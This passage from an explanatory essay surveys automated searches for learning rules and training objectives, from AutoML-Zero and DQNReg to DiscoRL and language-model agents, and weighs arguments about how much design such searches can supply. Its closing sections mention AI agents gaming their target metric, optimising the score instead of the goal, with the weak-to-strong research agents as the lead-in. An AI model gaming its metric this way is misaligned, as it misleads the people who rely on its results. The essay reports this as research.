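The scores here are invented, but the penalised loss is real. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues found it by this kind of search and named it DQNReg in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). Their J averages an agent's normalised reward over all its training episodes, so it favours fast learning as well as final skill.

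### Evolving rules from small parts

In 1994, Samy Bengio and colleagues used an evolutionary search to improve a learning rule for a network of four neurons. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) asked how far such a search could get starting from almost nothing. Each candidate was a program with three functions, one to set up a memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. The search could build these functions from a set of 65 operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

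The search began with empty programs. In each cycle it picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, changed the copy at random, added it to the population and removed the oldest program. Good programs are very rare in this space. Even in a simplified version, only about one random program in ten million beat ordinary linear regression on linear data. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and on nonlinear data random search found nothing.

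The most interesting experiment used data labelled by small neural networks with random weights. When the search used a single task, it evolved a program with that task's weights written into it. When it used 100 tasks, no single set of weights worked for all of them, and it evolved backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight in a network contributed to an error. So whether the search found a way of learning depended on how many tasks the outer measure covered. However, the experiment made the search much easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each function.

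Real and colleagues then removed those restrictions and evolved programs to tell apart pairs of image classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network that people had designed and tuned with the same total compute. It also beat that network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. The program added noise to its inputs, normalised its gradients and combined its weights from many training steps. Researchers already knew all these techniques, but the search assembled them from arithmetic. However, a two-layer network is a weak baseline, and the search space excluded convolution and batch normalisation, which the best image models of the time relied on.

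Co-Reyes and colleagues used larger building blocks. They searched over loss functions for DQN-style agents, written as graphs of up to 20 operations, where a single operation could be an entire neural network. To save compute, the search skipped any loss that behaved like one it had already tested, which applied to about 70% of proposals. It also dropped any loss if the agent trained with it failed at CartPole, an easy task of balancing a pole on a cart.

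When the search started from random graphs and trained agents on both CartPole and a moon-landing game, it rediscovered DQN's loss. With CartPole alone, it found a version of that loss without the discount, which CartPole doesn't need. Starting the search from DQN's loss instead of random graphs raised the final training score by 40% and led to new losses, including DQNReg.

Although the search trained agents only on three small grid worlds, DQNReg matched or beat DQN on almost all the other control and grid tasks. It also beat DQN on the four Atari games that Co-Reyes and colleagues report, scoring 65,516 against 39,544 on Road Runner, for example. The Atari evidence is weaker because it covers so few games and takes DQN's scores from an earlier paper. The discovery is also small, since one extra term with one constant takes very few bits to write down. The term makes sense in hindsight.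 DQN uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and the penalty lowers it. Human researchers were exploring similar corrections at about the same time.

### Language models that write losses

A language model can replace random mutation with informed guesses. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write losses for preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. These losses depend mainly on one quantity:

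ρ = log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))

Here w is the answer that people preferred, l is the one they rejected, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. A high ρ means that training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that people designed, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a constant.

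GPT-4 was given several known loss functions and their scores, wrote a new loss function in Python, and then received the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 also grades. After about 100 candidates, the best one scored 7.978 out of 10, compared with 7.888 for direct preference optimization (DPO).

That winner did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, a separate test, where its model beat GPT-4's answers 10.68% of the time, compared with 11.23% for DPO's model. Lu and colleagues instead recommend DiscoPOP, which reached 13.21% even though it ranked only sixth among the seven discovered losses that they list from the search. They chose it after the separate tests, so AlpacaEval is no longer an independent test of it, but it also did well or at least competitively on summarisation and on controlling the sentiment of text.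 DiscoPOP is a new blend of two familiar losses, DPO's and an exponential one, e^(−βρ), and it gives the exponential more weight as ρ rises.

An outer loop that uses less compute can work if its results transfer. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a search that learned a preference loss on simulated robots and only then applied it to language models. DiscoPOP's search, by contrast, had to fine-tune a language model for every candidate.

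Three systems from 2026 extend this approach. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised GRPO, keeping a family tree of earlier candidates with their code, results and written diagnoses. The best of 64 algorithms raised a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. The search used the same average to choose the best algorithms. Most of the gain, about 3.3 points, comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The share that the trained model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from eight problems to thirteen.

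In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite five components of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including the loss and the way the agent explores. The model first changed one component at a time, then several together. The search improved the average score on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting code. On nine simulated movement tasks, the median gain was 20.1% when the search began from the team's own version of soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control, but only 2.6% when it began from stronger public versions. Much of the larger gain therefore probably came from fixing weaknesses in the team's starting code.

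The discovered programs often carried over to other tasks. Li and colleagues ran four of them, each on eight movement tasks not used in its search. Three improved results on six or seven of the eight. The fourth improved results on only two because its code contained fixed step counts, so its schedules didn't adapt to the new tasks. Nearly all the winning programs had switched to losses that limit the effect of large errors, which is an established technique. One change, a schedule that moves between the lower of two reward estimates and their average during training, seems to have been new for soft actor-critic.

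In these systems, people decide what a candidate can look like. *OPTScientist* (2026) relaxes this slightly. Its agents search for language-model optimisers written in a small programming language. People chose the language's original vocabulary, but one agent can decide to extend the language minimally when it is too restrictive.

### A learning rule stored in a neural network

The strongest result in this area is DiscoRL, a learning rule developed at Google DeepMind and published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, rather than a formula. Each agent chooses actions and also outputs a set of numbers that have no meaning at the start. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and outputs as input, and produces targets for the agent to move towards.

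The outer loop improves the meta-network by gradient descent instead of trial and error. Let η be the meta-network's parameters. One inner step changes an agent's parameters from θ to θ′:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_η(θ)

Here α is the step size and L_η is the loss that the meta-network defines. If J is the agent's later reward, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

This "meta-gradient" shows how to change each parameter of the learning rule so that agents earn more reward, whereas an evolutionary search gets only one score for each trained agent. The system calculates the meta-gradient by working back through many updates and averaging over hundreds of agents in different games. This takes extra memory and computation because the system has to keep or recompute the details of the agents' training.

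Oh and colleagues learned a rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games that weren't used to learn it. They then added those collections to learn Disco103 and tested both rules on three more games, including NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. The rules beat or roughly matched the best hand-designed methods on several of these benchmarks. They also worked with larger agents and longer training than the search had used. The agents' extra outputs had no meaning at first, but came to predict large upcoming rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

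DiscoRL was a large advance. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches for reinforcement learning algorithms with minimal built-in structure had not yet succeeded, so it searched within a theoretical family that already contained a leading method. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier attempt at a more open search, had followed the same basic plan as DiscoRL, learning both what an agent should predict and how to learn from the predictions.

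Later tests by others give mixed results on how well Disco103 works in new settings. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small agents on six classic tasks, including four Atari games in which the agents read the game's memory rather than its screen. Disco103 beat DQN on two tasks and lost to it on four. The agents were far smaller than those used to discover Disco103, and they trained for much less time, so the study tests the rule outside its usual conditions and doesn't disprove the original results.

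Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks, although the rule had come from games with a single learner. In a shared-kitchen game, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, averaged 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 was behind MAPPO after about 131,000 steps but ahead after about a million. Team scores could be misleading, because in the shorter navigation runs the teams using Disco103 improved while the agent that used the rule got slightly worse when paired with its original partner.

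Neural rules are hard for people to read. With a symbolic rule such as DQNReg, a researcher can see the penalty on high estimates and guess when the rule will fail. But according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), symbolic rules scale badly when the algorithm has many inputs or keeps a memory of its own. The paper suggests that many systems could benefit from including a language model in the loop.

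### How much people had already built in

All of these searches relied on human choices about the surrounding system. The figure for DiscoRL's compute comes from Gaspard.

| System | Outer measure | Compute | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Accuracy on small image tasks | 10,000 CPU processes, usually for five days | The three functions, the memory, learning from one example at a time |
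| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Reward during training | 300 CPUs for about 72 hours | The use of Q, the network, the optimiser, how the agent explores |
| Lu and colleagues | MT-Bench | About 100 fine-tuning runs | The starting model, the ranked answers, all other settings |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward in 103 games | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours | The games, their rewards, the form of the agents' outputs |
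| Xia and colleagues | Average mathematics score | 64 algorithms, each trained on eight GPUs | The starting model, the problems, the main training settings |
| Li and colleagues | Reward on one task | About 87 GPU-hours per search | Everything outside the five components |

The size of the building blocks explains much of the difference between these projects. Small blocks, such as multiplication, can express rules that nobody has thought of, but almost every combination of them is useless. Using large blocks, such as entire loss functions, makes good candidates common but keeps the search close to what people already know. A language model changes this trade-off because it can write any code and most of its candidates still run, but its best losses have so far stayed close to the literature it learned from. DiscoRL doesn't use formulas, and its rule is probably the one people were least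 likely to have written down themselves, but it needed by far the most specialised hardware.

### Choosing an objective and inventing one

An agent can change a training objective by choosing another from the literature, without inventing a new one. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this difference. It gives AI agents tools for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The agents choose the data, the objective for each stage and the order of the stages.

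Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours improving Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. They could write their own training algorithms and got no research advice. They raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3 on six tasks, and from 9.2 to 48.2 on a separate set of tasks that they didn't know existed. The work cost about $12,000. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 66.5 and 47.9, and the differences are not statistically significant. Alibaba's versions that reason at length before answering scored higher, at up to 80.5 and 63.0.

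The agents' recipe had four stages:

1. They trained the model on worked solutions from public datasets.
2. They used GRPO to reward correct answers.
3. They averaged the parameters of several agents' models, and then pushed the result further away from the starting model.
4. They had the merged model solve problems several times, kept the shortest correct solution to each and trained on those.

All four methods were already known. Three came with the starter code, and the agents wrote the programs for the fourth. This is a search at level 3, since the objective changes between stages, but the agents were choosing among existing methods. If each of four stages can use any of the four methods, there are only 256 possible sequences. The hard part was finding the data, settings and starting checkpoint that made a sequence work.

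One change goes a little beyond the menu. An agent noticed that its model fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most probable next token, as it did in the evaluation of five of the six tasks. GRPO didn't fix this, because it trained on answers sampled with some randomness, which rarely loop. The agent had GRPO generate a quarter of its answers without randomness. Together with a new set of training problems, this raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3. Diagnosing the fault and designing a sensible remedy is real research, but the agent didn't change GRPO's formula.

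The goal partly explains the lack of new objectives. Zhou and colleagues asked for the highest possible score within a few days, and a competent human team would also start with methods it knows work. But the agents also narrowed their options quickly. All four built on the same public dataset within the first hour, and they dropped two alternative lines of work after one round of experiments each. Athanor therefore shows that agents can run a whole post-training project with known objectives, but it gives much less evidence about whether they could invent a better objective if they had to.

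### Clune's case for learning everything

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) makes the broadest argument for automating these choices. It contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. On the other, they build an AI-generating algorithm, which starts from something simple and learns everything it needs.

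Clune begins with a pattern in the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the whole system, which worked better and applied to more tasks. Clune expects the same shift from hand design to learning in machine learning's own components. He says architectures, learning algorithms and training environments would all have to be learned.

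Clune's other argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution, a simple process that involves no understanding of intelligence, produced the human mind. But it needed an enormous amount of computation, and he treats how to do the same with far less as an open question.

Evolution shows that an outer search can be enough to produce general intelligence, but not that such a search is necessary or that anyone has enough compute to run one. Clune agrees that the manual route might produce general intelligence first, though he thinks his own route is more likely to. The historical record suggests a trend from hand-designed to learned parts, but learned parts outperform hand-designed ones only once there is enough data and compute. People also continue to design other parts of the system. When learning replaced hand-made features in vision, they still designed the networks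 and the training methods. DiscoRL replaced a hand-made learning rule, but people still designed the 103 games.

Progress on the three parts has been uneven. The best single result, DiscoRL, is in learning algorithms. In architectures, automated search had already produced record-setting image classifiers when Clune wrote, but people designed the Transformer, on which today's language models still depend. Clune called generating training environments the least studied part and probably the hardest, and it still seems to have advanced least. This also affects the search for learning rules. Oh and colleagues found that their rules improved as the games became more numerous, varied and complex, so the search will be limited if people have to make every game.

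With GREMLIN, Gaspard tried to remove that limit by replacing the human-made games in DiscoRL's method with random neural networks. One network takes a list of 32 numbers and one of four actions and computes the next list, while two others determine the reward. Agents learn nothing useful from most random games, so Gaspard kept only those in which a version of DQN learned to beat simple strategies, such as repeating one action. The choice of games therefore still depended on a human-designed algorithm. The training set consisted of sixteen of the games that passed this test.

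The resulting rule learned something general, since it beat its untrained starting version on all sixteen training games, four unseen generated games, and six human-made games. But it scored below DQN on all six human-made games and was unreliable on some. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average of 297 points, while the other two scored 19 and 34, less than agents with the untrained rule. Gaspard suggests that the games may have been too alike, the training too short, or both. The single training run lasted 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

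## What an outer loop costs and how much design it can supply

To score a candidate, an outer loop has to train a model with it, which can take anywhere from minutes to months. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that this slowness limits what such a loop can contribute to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can build up an understanding of any subject, as people do. He reasons that a slow search returns little information, so it can set the adjustable parts of a learning algorithm that people designed, but it can't do most of the designing. If he is right, such a search could refine a paradigm but not originate one.

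### How many bits a search returns

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an outer loop tests a change and then keeps or discards it, that decision carries at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable. When a change survives with probability p, the decision carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. About 20 of the 700 changes in Karpathy's nanochat run survived, so each decision carried about 0.19 bits, and two days of experiments came to roughly 130.

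Choosing the best of N equally promising candidates provides log₂ N bits of information. Choosing the best of 1,024 therefore provides ten bits and takes 1,024 training runs, while twenty bits would take about a million runs. A search that builds each trial on the last is more efficient, since 1,024 successive keep-or-discard decisions can provide up to 1,024 bits, but its runs can't all happen at once.

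These figures count only the information in the decision. A score that reliably separates 16 levels of quality can carry four bits, and an error report can carry more, if whatever proposes the next candidate can use it.

Byrnes thinks an AGI's learning algorithm would be especially slow to test. People take years to build a common-sense picture of the world, and he expects an early AGI to need at least weeks or months each time it learns from scratch. Suppose a trial takes a month. Ten years of keep-or-discard decisions would then supply at most 120 bits. Running 1,000 candidates side by side each month and keeping the best would raise that to about 1,200 bits, but would take 1,000 times the computing power. Byrnes doubts that programmers would wait for such a search to finish, and expects them instead to inspect each result, form a hypothesis and run smaller tests.

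Inner loops have no such shortage. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, used gigabytes of game experience to set its network's parameters, but people wrote the learning algorithm that set them. Byrnes concludes that automated design suits algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as an image classifier, which can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like. A learning algorithm may run for weeks and rests on a few simple principles, so he thinks it suits human designers better.

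This last point fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If good learning algorithms are simple, they take few bits to specify, so a search wouldn't need to supply many. The difficulty is finding them. A blind search for one particular 40-bit formula needs about 2⁴⁰ trials, or roughly a trillion, whereas a search that gets useful information from every trial might need only dozens. The number of trials therefore depends heavily on whether partly right designs score better than wrong ones.

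### A formula inside thousands of lines of code

Byrnes gave his best example in the comments under his post. A commenter had asked why the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't count as a machine inventing a learning algorithm, since it had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the method behind DQN's loss. Byrnes answered that anyone who wanted to run the best algorithm from that search would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code, all based on what people know about reinforcement learning, and that the evolved loss function would fill one gap in that code. He calculated that the loss function holds at most 104 bits.

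5,000 lines of code at only 20 bits each would hold 100,000 bits, about a thousand times as much as the formula. Byrnes also found the rediscovery unsurprising, because Co-Reyes and colleagues had deliberately made their search language expressive enough to represent existing algorithms. Their search stopped after about 20,000 programs, and picking the best of 20,000 unrelated programs supplies about 14 bits. An evolutionary search can gain more than that, because good programs become the parents of later ones, but the finished formula still can't hold more than 104 bits.

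AutoML-Zero is a harder case for Byrnes's argument, because its search started from empty programs and basic mathematics. Real and colleagues estimate that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹², so finding one takes about 40 bits of information. They could search for such rare algorithms because their tasks were tiny. One processor core could test up to 10,000 candidates a second, and at that rate 10¹² trials take about three years. One GPU running Karpathy's five-minute trials would need nearly ten million years for the same number. Real and colleagues also relied on evolution, which can build on partly successful programs.

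So Byrnes's conclusion depends heavily on his premise about speed. A blind search can find a whole learning algorithm when each trial takes a fraction of a millisecond. But the algorithms it found were small, and nobody knows how to test a candidate algorithm for general intelligence that quickly.

### Solving the core problem twice

Byrnes separately objects to an ambitious version of the plan, in which the outer loop produces a model that already knows a great deal and can keep learning without limit after the outer loop is switched off. He points out that the outer and inner algorithms would then both need the central ability to build an understanding of the world. People wrote the outer algorithm, which stores that understanding in the model's parameters. The inner algorithm, which nobody wrote, would have to keep extending it while running, using a different mechanism and storing the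 results in the network's temporary activity.

Training such a model is also awkward. If the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions on it, the model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it already knows, the less training rewards learning. This problem didn't arise in evolution because a genome of less than a gigabyte can't hold much of an adult's knowledge, so a brain has to learn. Byrnes expects that programmers with a good outer learning algorithm would leave it running while people used the system.

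Several commenters replied that GPT-3 already did some of this, since it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Byrnes accepted that this was a kind of learning but doubted it was the kind AGI needs. His objection is weaker if the inner learner doesn't have to be complete. If a model learns usefully within a single task and its developers retrain it now and then, the two algorithms split the work.

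### Replies to the bits argument

The same commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes reads the lesson more narrowly, as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess. He points out that all of Sutton's success stories are learning algorithms that people wrote, and asks whether anyone thinks inventing the Transformer was a step in the wrong direction. This seems a fair reading of Sutton, but it doesn't rule out that general methods will also replace hand-written learning algorithms, as Clune expects.

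Another of the commenter's examples was population-based training, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the writer Gwern, explains how the method worked in an earlier project, in which 30 agents learned to play capture-the-flag. Within each game, an agent learned from frequent internal rewards for things like taking a flag. After a set of matches, an outer loop replaced the agents that lost most with copies of better ones, altering the copies' settings and the size of their reward for each event. A win or a loss provides at most one bit of information about all the actions every agent took in a game, so learning from it is very slow. The outer loop uses it anyway because winning is the real goal, and an agent can collect internal rewards and still lose.

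This example supports Byrnes on how much information an outer loop supplies, since the loop adjusted only some settings and reward values. But a few bits can matter enormously. Flipping the sign of a loss function takes one bit and reverses what training optimizes for. If today's recipe is missing one short but crucial idea, an outer loop might be able to supply it. Byrnes more or less accepts this, since he conceded in the same exchange that AGI might be "just a few more outer-loop searches away", though he doubted it. He does rule out a search that designs an elaborate learning system whose workings nobody understands.

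Results since 2021 have somewhat weakened that claim too. Byrnes remarked that searches for whole learning algorithms, if there were any, had not led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL, from 2025, rivals the best hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, and its rule is hard for people to interpret. Its meta-gradients overcame the shortage of bits, but they work only if the system can differentiate through the inner loop and the inner loop improves measurably within a short stretch of training. Atari agents meet both conditions, but an algorithm whose benefits appear only after months of learning would fail the second.

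Commenters also disputed how much design an outer loop would need to supply. One compared its job to laying out the hundreds of regions found in most human brains. Byrnes guessed that specifying which regions connect to which, and with what settings, would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, not millions. A few thousand informative trials could supply that much. He didn't count this as a success for automated search, because people would still have designed and understood the main mechanism. A search can plainly tune a known mechanism, but this argument leaves open whether it can invent a new one.

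### The price of the trials

Computing power, like information, limits an outer loop. If a full training run takes C operations and each of N trials uses a fraction s of that, the search takes N × s × C operations. Suppose, for illustration, that a full run takes 10²⁶ operations. A thousand full-sized trials would take 10²⁹, while a thousand trials at one ten-thousandth of full scale would take 10²⁵, a tenth of a single full run. The choice of scale can therefore make the difference between an impossible search and one that needs relatively little computing power.

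Screening candidates with small trials works only if small results predict large ones. Suppose that one of the 1,000 candidates is better at full scale, and that the small test passes it 90% of the time but also passes 5% of the others. About 51 candidates would survive, and testing them all at full scale would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, 500 times as many as the small trials. Intermediate tests can remove some false positives with less compute, but they can't recover a good candidate that the first test rejected.

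Small tests are likely to be least reliable for the most radical candidates. Karpathy's changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but both models are from the same family and train the same way. A new kind of learner might look poor when small or early in training, and researchers would have no record of how such systems scale. Shrinking a trial also doesn't help much if the ability being tested takes a long time to appear, such as mastering an unfamiliar subject over several months.

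Byrnes also expects the resulting system to run slowly. If a search produces a method inside a large network and nobody understands it, programmers can't rewrite it efficiently. A network that needs something like ordinary computer memory, for example, might have to imitate it with matrix multiplications, and he expects such workarounds to slow the system by orders of magnitude. A commenter expected the slowdown to be far less than tenfold, because developers can choose an architecture that suits the hardware. Neither had measured the slowdown. Because progress in meta-learning had been weak up to 2021, the same commenter raised the estimate of the computation needed for a fully automated approach from about 10²⁸ operations to 10³³, but didn't rule the approach out.

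### Evolution as the extreme case

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation an outer loop would need if it started with almost nothing. Biological anchors are quantities from nature that might indicate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). The largest, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

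Ajeya Cotra took this period to be about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ operations a second, so

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

That equals 10¹⁵ training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She gave the evolution anchor only a 10% chance of being the best guide to the amount required, because she expected engineers to do better than evolution. Natural populations aren't sized to save computation, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second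 of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

Cotra's genome anchor is more relevant to the bits argument. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. This is a loose upper bound on how much design evolution put into it, since much of the genome has nothing to do with learning. Cotra considered whether researchers could likewise search over compact descriptions of large brains. Her median estimate was about 3 × 10³³ operations, far below the evolution anchor. But she doubted that anyone could quickly design such a description, or that existing training methods could search through it.

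*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects critics' arguments for moving the evolution estimate in both directions. Some critics pointed out that evolution also needed an environment. Nuño Sempere's estimate for simulating one starts at 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which barely affects the total. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would raise the total to 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil argued that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Accounting for this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, on the other hand, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that the anchor deserved only 3% of the weight.

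Ahuja and Schmidt made their own estimate from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. Converting that energy to computation at the human body's efficiency gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, and using the brain's efficiency gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. Both are close to Cotra's figure. They also distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to get the same result, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement.

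Later assessments of Cotra's report mostly concern other parts of it. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that her forecast of AGI in the 2050s came out too late mainly because she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Removing the extreme anchors, including evolution, barely changes her result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations, but her report has 10⁴¹.) *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, and argues that Cotra got the hard part, the computation that AGI requires, seriously wrong. For outer loops, her evolution anchor is best read as a rough estimate of the computation needed for a search with no designer. It doesn't estimate how much computation a search would need if it began with everything people already know about machine learning.

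### A proposer that has read the literature

Byrnes contrasted automated search with what he called the usual engineering approach, in which people try to understand a problem, form hypotheses and test them. In 2021 only people could do this kind of engineering. Now language-model agents, such as those of Ning and colleagues, do a version of it too. Byrnes's argument is strong against blind search, but the two options he described don't include an automated engineer.

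Using a language model to propose programs also changes the arithmetic. Suppose again that one random program in 10¹² is any good, but that one in every 100 programs from a language model is. The model supplies about 33 of the 40 bits before the first experiment, so the trials have to supply only the other seven. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. The bits argument limits how much a search can learn from its own trials, but not how much information the proposer starts with. Byrnes could fairly reply that people still did most of the design, since the model learned it from their papers and code.

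*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides some evidence on where the information comes from in practice. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and a selection procedure decides which ones it sees next. The paper compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system of this kind, with two simple alternatives on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first alternative, which draws independent programs from a model and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, did so on six.

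If the selection procedure were supplying most of the design, removing it should have hurt results much more than that. How people set up the problem had a larger effect. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal hints. This comparison is suggestive at best, because most problems had only one ShinkaEvolve run and none involved inventing a training objective. Still, it fits what Real and colleagues had noted about older searches, that sophisticated methods often do only slightly better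 than random choice when people fill the search space with good candidates.

This help can also narrow a search. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which studied language-model searches for faster computer systems, found that a very strong starting program could limit the search to shallow adjustments. On a scheduling problem, evolution gave better results from a simple greedy policy than from a more sophisticated one. On a data-reordering task, though, the search stagnated when the starting program was too simple. Hints sped up the search but narrowed what it explored. The paper recommends starting from three to five varied programs. But Co-Reyes and colleagues got their best results by starting from DQN's known loss, so a strong start doesn't always prevent a search from finding something new.

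A language model generates some ideas often, so finding them takes few bits of selection, and others so rarely that finding them takes many. If it would generate a certain design only once in 10¹² attempts, sampling from it is no better than blind search for that design, however good the design is. A new paradigm may well be that unlikely, since by definition it departs from the assumptions behind most of the literature. But a model's chance of generating an idea doesn't depend only on how often the idea appears in its training data. The model can reason from a failed experiment to an explanation, and from there to a design that no paper contains, with each step making the next more likely. Human researchers reach new paradigms in much the same way, and they too can run only a few large experiments.

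## How a search can judge a change to its own goal

An automated search that produced a better paradigm would still need a way to identify it as better. Searches for learning rules avoid this problem because people choose a fixed score for ranking the candidates. A search that can also change the score needs a way to distinguish a better goal from one that is merely easier to reach.

### Why neither score can settle the matter

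Suppose a loop judges every recipe by bits per byte on web text, as Karpathy's autoresearch does. An agent then proposes to follow text training with a stage that rewards correct answers to arithmetic problems. The results might look like this:

| Recipe | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A: text only | 0.80 | 20% |
| B: text, then rewards | 0.81 | 70% |

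The loop rejects recipe B. Next-token training has already pushed the model towards the lowest loss it can reach on web text. The reward stage then changes the same parameters to increase reward, so the loss will probably rise a little. The figures are invented, and the rise is a deduction from how the two objectives work. The benefit on other measures is well documented, though. Athanor, for example, made large gains from post-training stages that included GRPO.

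Now suppose the agent can replace the metric, and it switches to the share of problems solved. Recipe B now wins, but the old and new scores have no common scale. Any recipe can be ranked first by some metric, such as one that gives it a score of 1 and every other recipe 0. If a recipe improves both scores, the agent can prefer it without having to choose between the metrics.

A search can use a higher metric to rank its metrics, for instance by how well they predict success at useful work, but someone has to choose that higher metric. If the search can revise the higher metric too, it again needs a way to judge the change. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) point out in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that optimising the objective itself only moves the problem of specifying it, and the opportunity to game it, up one level. The systems built so far stop this regress by holding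 something fixed, and they differ mainly in what they fix.

Small-scale tests can also mislead, as they did with the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2020. It scored a few percentage points below the then-standard convolutional networks of similar size when they trained it only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but matched or beat them when the researchers trained it first on much larger collections of up to 300 million pictures. A search that screened designs on ImageNet alone would probably have rejected it.

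### Agents that optimise the score instead of the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Automated researchers optimize hard for their targets, as Anthropic found in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem mirrors a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

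The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and s is its accuracy under the method being tested. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. They did better when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels.

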